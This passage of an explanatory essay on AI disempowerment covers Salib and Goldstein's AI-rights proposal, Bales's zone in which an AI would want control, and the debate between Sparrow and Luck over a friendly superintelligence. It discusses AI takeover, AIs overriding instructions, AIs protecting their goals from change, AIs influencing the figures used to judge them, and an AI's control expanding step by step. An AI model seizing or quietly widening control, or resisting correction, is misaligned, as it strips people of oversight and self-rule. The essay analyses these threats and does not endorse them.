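Salib and Goldstein instead want AIs to have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, much as companies do. They don't think AIs need political rights. People could then give an AI computing power in exchange for a cancer cure, for example, and both sides could enforce the deal in court. Each deal would be small, but there could be billions of them, and both sides would lose them all in a war. AIs with property would also have something to lose, so fines and other penalties could deter them.

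Suppose that future trade adds 4 points to each side's payoff in the table as long as both stay peaceful. Peace is now worth 7, and attacking a peaceful partner is still worth only 5, so neither side gains by attacking first. But a side that expects an attack still does better to attack as well, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Trade therefore makes peace possible but not certain, since each side also has to believe that the other will stay peaceful. A clear, familiar law could help with that.

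The proposal has less to offer if AIs keep getting stronger. If an AI could gain 10 points by attacking peaceful people, the 7 points from peace would no longer deter it. People who expected this might attack while they still could, which would bring the dilemma back. AIs might also use the money they earned to become stronger. Salib and Goldstein think this worry is less likely to come true than it seems, because the gains from trade would be so large. They expect people to remain useful for a long time through comparative advantage, even to AIs that are better at everything. As the Sylvanians show, though, people could remain useful and still earn too little to live on.

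They accept that an AI that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them. Their proposal therefore gives an AI a reason not to start a war it might lose, but offers much less protection from an AI that has already won.

### AIs that are too weak or too strong to want control

Bales's Goldilocks zone is a similar middle range, in which an AI is strong enough to control people but still needs their labour or fears their resistance. If AI ability rises gradually, some AI will probably pass through this zone. It might control people for a time, then lose interest once it no longer needed or feared them. If ability rises in a big jump, AIs might skip the zone. Uneven abilities could widen the zone. For example, an AI that was brilliant at hacking and persuasion but bad at controlling robots might be able to seize power while still needing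 people to repair its power lines.

Even within the zone, an AI might do better to trade than to use force. The winner of a war also loses resources. People would fight back with whatever AIs they still controlled, and might find allies among the attacker's rivals. An AI that wanted human labour could pay for it, and it could make people less of a threat by giving them a stake in continued trade.

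Bales cites research which found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many partners can make war more likely, because each country then depends less on any one of the others. This suggests that trade would protect people best if there were only one advanced AI. But people could find allies among the AIs only if there were several, so the two reasons for expecting peace, trade and alliances, partly conflict. Peaceful trade could also give an AI power over people, just as critics say rich countries gain power over poor ones by lending to them.

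An AI above the zone would have no reason to rule people and, by the same reasoning, little reason to trade with them. It could still harm them by taking what they need. For example, it might find it easier to steal a power station than to build one.

An AI could also harm humans by using resources they need. A farmer who drains a marsh neither needs nor fears the frogs, but they still lose their home. Yudkowsky, whom Bales quotes, extends this even to human bodies, writing of an AI that you are "made out of atoms that it can use for something else".

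Bales thinks it is far from established that any AI will be as insatiable as Yudkowsky's line implies. If one were, the size of space would do little to protect humans at first, because the AI would have to build its first rockets and solar collectors with metal and energy from Earth.

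## Power held but not used: the dispute over a friendly AI

A dominant AI might also care about people, look after them well and never overrule them. Many people who worry about AI would call that a success. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks it would be a disaster, because people would be free only as long as the AI allowed it.

### Minsky's pets

Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer, gave the best-known description of such a future. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about an early robot, quotes him as saying that once computers took control, people might never get it back and would survive "at their sufferance". He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

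Minsky was talking about computers that ran a country's economy or its nuclear defences. Such a computer could be dangerous without hating anyone, because if it could write its own programs, it might override instructions meant to protect people. He thought switching it off would be like cutting off the country's food supply, and would leave Americans at the mercy of the Russians, who he thought were only about three years behind in AI. Like Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, his computers get power from people who depend on them and fear a rival.

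In the same article Minsky predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, so his forecasts deserve little trust. He may not have meant the remark about pets seriously either. Horgan (2026) recalls in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”* that before he met Minsky in 1993, a former associate begged him not to use an outrageous remark unless Minsky said it three times. Still, the idea appeals to some people. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as saying that we want to be "the family pet".

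### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow starts from the philosopher Philip Pettit's defense of republican freedom. Pettit thinks you are free only if nobody has the power to stop you at will from doing what you want, whereas on a more common view it is enough that nobody does stop you. He gives the example of a horse whose rider lets it go where it pleases. The horse is still not free in Pettit's sense, because the rider holds the reins and could use them at any time.

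According to Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. It has the capacity to interfere.
2. It can do so on an arbitrary basis.
3. The interference affects choices that the other party is in a position to make.

Interference is arbitrary, in the sense used here, if the person affected has no control over it, so even kind and sensible interference can be arbitrary. Suppose you give a friend the key to your drinks cupboard and tell her to return it only at a day's notice. If she refuses to open the cupboard tonight, she interferes with your choice but doesn't dominate you, because she is following your instructions. *Digital Domination* (2025) draws the general lesson that republican freedom is both more and less than an absence of interference, since you can lose it when nobody interferes and keep it when somebody does.

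Sparrow applies this to AI. In a slightly shortened version of Luck's reconstruction, the argument runs:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
4. Even a friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
5. We should therefore not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

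Most people would object to the fourth step, arguing that a friendly AI would interfere only for our own good. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. The AI would act on its own judgement of what was good for us, and we could do nothing about it if we disagreed.

The AI might ask people what they wanted and take their answers seriously. Good governments do this too, but Sparrow thinks consultation keeps citizens free only because they can also contest the government's decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence, so they could not make it listen if it stopped.

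Sparrow's argument therefore applies even to an AI with good intentions, because it concerns what the AI could do, and intentions affect only what it will do. He accepts that people would stay free if the AI could never act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. But he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine limited in this way would be a genuine agent. Making its wants permanent would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of people's interests.

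Sparrow sees a deep tension between an AI's freedom and ours, and researchers have found something similar in existing language models. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) reports studies that trained models on different sets of written principles. Some principles would help a model flourish if it were capable of flourishing, and others were meant to make it safer for people. There was a substantial trade-off between flourishing and safety. The studies measured what models agreed to and chose in tests, so they are only indirect evidence about a superintelligence.

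An obedient AI would not remove the problem either, because everyone else would live at the mercy of whoever directed it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that there could be several such people, each with an AI.

### What unused power does to people

Pettit calls his rough test for domination the eyeball test. In a free society people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, even if some are much richer than others. Sparrow thinks nobody could do this with a superintelligence. People would have a strong incentive to please it, as dogs please their owners, and worrying about how it might react would make it harder for them to plan.

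Power can have these effects without anyone using it. A tenant whose landlord can evict her at any time may never complain about the broken boiler, even if he has never evicted anybody. The eyeball test is a good reply to anyone who thinks unused power makes no difference. It is less convincing if people come to trust the AI completely, because they might then stop fearing it. Sparrow would say they were still unfree, but he could no longer point to their fear as evidence.

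*Digital Domination* also mentions philosophers, including Ian Carter, who reject the republican view and judge freedom by interference instead. They can take into account how likely interference is. On this view, if an AI were almost certain never to interfere, people would be almost as free as if it were unable to. The disagreement is partly about what "freedom" means, but people who side with Carter still need a reason to believe interference is unlikely.

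### Luck's reply: would you want God to exist?

Luck tests Sparrow's argument by putting God in place of the AI. If a friendly superintelligence would dominate us because it could interfere, so would a good God. Anyone who accepts the argument should hope that God doesn't exist, whether or not they believe in God. Luck expects many people to find this hard to accept.

He borrows a fairly minimal idea of God from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, in which God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Goodness follows from God's knowledge and freedom, because such a God would know the best thing to do and nothing irrational would stop God from doing it. This God must be able to intervene in the world but need never have done so.

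Luck then looks for a difference that would let Sparrow object to the AI but not to God:

- **Goodness.** God would interfere only for good reasons, but so might a benevolent dictator, and Sparrow has already rejected that defence.
- **Consultation.** God might consider what people wanted before, say, flooding the world. They still couldn't remove God from power.
- **Limits on what God can want.** A perfectly good God cannot want to do wrong, yet people usually still think of God as an agent. You are presumably unable to want to torture a child for fun, and you are an agent too. An AI that could not want to be unfriendly might therefore also be one, despite Sparrow's doubts.
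- **Equality.** Nobody could look God in the eye as an equal, so God fails the eyeball test as well.

Luck finds no relevant difference, and then questions the first step of the argument, that we should want to be free. He imagines two futures in which people use a friendly superintelligence to develop technologies that make them decadent and fearful, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In the first future, the AI can't act against human interests, and people destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, it can, and it stops them.

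The AI in the second future dominates people, but Luck thinks that future is clearly better. He concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have while somebody is still able to stop us for the right reasons. He calls this being optimally free. The reasons would have to be weighty. It would be wrong to step in whenever a parent scolded a child a little too harshly, but right to stop a parent from burning the child with a cigarette.

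Luck's other example is parents. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because taking it away would deprive the children of good care and intimacy, which matter more. She still wants parents to dominate their children as little as possible. Luck uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, not to claim that adults are like children.

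### What Sparrow can answer

Sparrow could point out that God is good by definition in Luck's argument, so no one has to check, whereas an AI would be only as good as its makers made it. People would have to check the AI, and if they found something wrong after it had gained decisive power, they could do nothing about it. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have this power.

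The two futures also support Luck's argument less than they seem to. Both contain a superintelligence, so comparing them shows which kind is better but not whether people should build one. In his story, people become decadent through technologies they created with the AI's help. The second AI therefore saves the aliens from a danger that might never have existed without it.

Parents are a weak comparison for a different reason. Humans might never catch up with a superintelligence the way children catch up with their parents, and no court could remove humans from its power the way a court can take a child away from a cruel parent.

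Luck's proposal also requires a way to tell whether an AI is dominating people for the right reasons. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority can be legitimate if people do better by following it, which they can judge from its record without understanding its reasoning. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, calls this the most promising route to legitimate rule by AI, but doubts that it would work for a superintelligence. Legislators can judge a central bank because they can see whether it has met its inflation target. A superintelligence might change the world so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it, and it could influence the figures people use to judge it.

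Contesting a decision would be hard for the same reason. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't yet read, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human mind could follow. If an AI's reasoning were of the second kind, the AI could publish all of it and people still couldn't tell whether to object.

Luck is right, though, that freedom is not the only thing worth having. Sparrow accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, although he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular. If the alternative were extinction, most people would presumably choose to be pets. This weakens his conclusion. His argument shows that a friendly superintelligence would deprive people of something very valuable, but not that the loss would always outweigh the benefits.

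### How far control could extend

Sparrow treats any AI that could overrule people as their master, but people would care a great deal about how much the AI actually controlled. The table compares four degrees of control with the three forms of disempowerment that Bales distinguishes.

| What the AI does | Domination | Loss of influence over civilisation | Loss of a good daily life |
|---|---|---|---|
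| Could interfere but never does | Yes, if people can't check it | No | No |
| Controls weapons and rival AI | Yes, if people can't check it | Partly | No |
| Controls civilisation's course | Depends on whether people can deter it | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Controls daily life | Yes, if people can't check it | Almost certainly | Depends on its rules |

Bales gives an example of the second degree. An AI that wanted to make sure people never threatened it might only have to keep them away from a small number of dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. People could still choose their work, raise families and elect parliaments, and would lose very little of what they do from day to day.

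That control would be narrow in scope but important. The technologies most dangerous to the AI would be weapons that could destroy it and other AIs that could replace it, and people would need these same technologies to remove it from power. People could pass any law they liked about schools or taxes, but only because the AI had no objection.

In Bales's example of the third degree, people keep Earth while AI systems hold the rest of the galaxy. He also considers a single society of humans and AIs in which the AIs have most of the control. If the AIs had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, this might be a just arrangement once the society existed. But Bales adds that this is no reason to think it desirable when people are deciding whether to create the AIs. Similarly, parents with six children owe each child a fair share of their attention, but that is no reason to have six children.

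An AI could also steer civilisation by shaping what people believe and want. Humans would still make every decision, so Bales doesn't count this as a loss of influence in his strict sense, though he thinks it raises similar issues. People would find this steering very hard to notice, because they would be getting what they had voted for.

Control of daily life is the most intrusive degree. One scenario in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) is a "benevolent dictator", an AI that governs people for their own benefit. It might limit waste and pollution, protect other beings, or protect people from themselves. The paper points out that any government limits freedom too. Pettit would answer that a council and an AI could set the same speed limit, but residents can get the council to change it.

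A dictator of this kind would not necessarily ruin anyone's daily life. Most people would hardly notice if it banned only motorcycle racing. But if it chose their jobs and friends, they would lose much of their ability to build good lives of their own, even if it fed them well.

### From small matters to large ones

The economist Jakub Growiec suggested in 2026 that an AI might at first leave people free in matters it cared less about, and only later narrow that freedom. People might not notice until it was too late. Growiec offers this as one possibility among several and gives no evidence that it is likely, but it shows why the amount of control an AI has now is a poor guide to how much it will have later. He also has a strong intuition, which he says he can't prove, that people would not accept losing control even if nobody came to harm.

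An AI's control could grow even if the AI didn't plan it. Rost imagines a superintelligence with a limited legal role, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty, and describes three ways the role might grow. Parliaments could see it working well and vote to give it other jobs. In a pandemic or a financial crash, it could go beyond its legal powers, succeed, and get approval afterwards. The limits of its job could also be unclear, since an arms treaty affects trade and trade affects energy.

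Each of these pressures has a possible remedy. A constitution that is hard to amend would slow the first, rules agreed before a crisis would help with the second, and an independent body could settle disputes about the third. But all three pressures would act at once, and somebody would have to enforce the remedies against an AI that could get around them. The AI would also usually have a good case for doing more, because it would do most jobs better than people.

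### What could make restraint last

Some rulers have given up power voluntarily. In 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator to deal with a military crisis. He ended it within sixteen days and resigned at once, although he could have stayed in office for six months. Rost thinks the dictatorship worked as an institution because a dictator had only a limited advantage over other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he hadn't. None of these conditions would hold for an AI with decisive power.

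Fear of human weapons could also restrain an AI, but only until it found a way to disarm people. An AI at the second degree of control would already have done so.

Restraint that came from the AI's own goals might last much longer. A good emperor may leave the throne to a terrible son when he dies, but an AI need not die. Omohundro's argument that advanced AIs would protect their goals from change also applies to friendly goals. An AI that wanted people to run their own lives would have a reason to keep that goal and to make sure any successor shared it. But it would protect a slightly mistaken goal just as carefully.

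Even a small risk of change adds up over time. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that the AI will start to overrule people. The chance that it does so within a thousand years is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If the yearly risk instead halved every decade, the total risk would never exceed about 2%. People who care only about actual interference could therefore accept an AI whose goals became steadily more secure, but they would have nearly as much reason as Sparrow to reject one whose yearly risk stayed the same.

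Several AIs might also restrain one another, and Rost thinks any workable arrangement would probably need this. Bales suggests that AIs that cared about people could set up institutions to stop other AIs from gaining power over humans. That would protect people from a single AI that changed its mind, but they would still depend on the group's goodwill unless they had some say in its decisions. They might have that say if each AI needed human support against its rivals, for instance because people owned the power stations. AIs that needed nothing from people could settle their disputes without consulting them.
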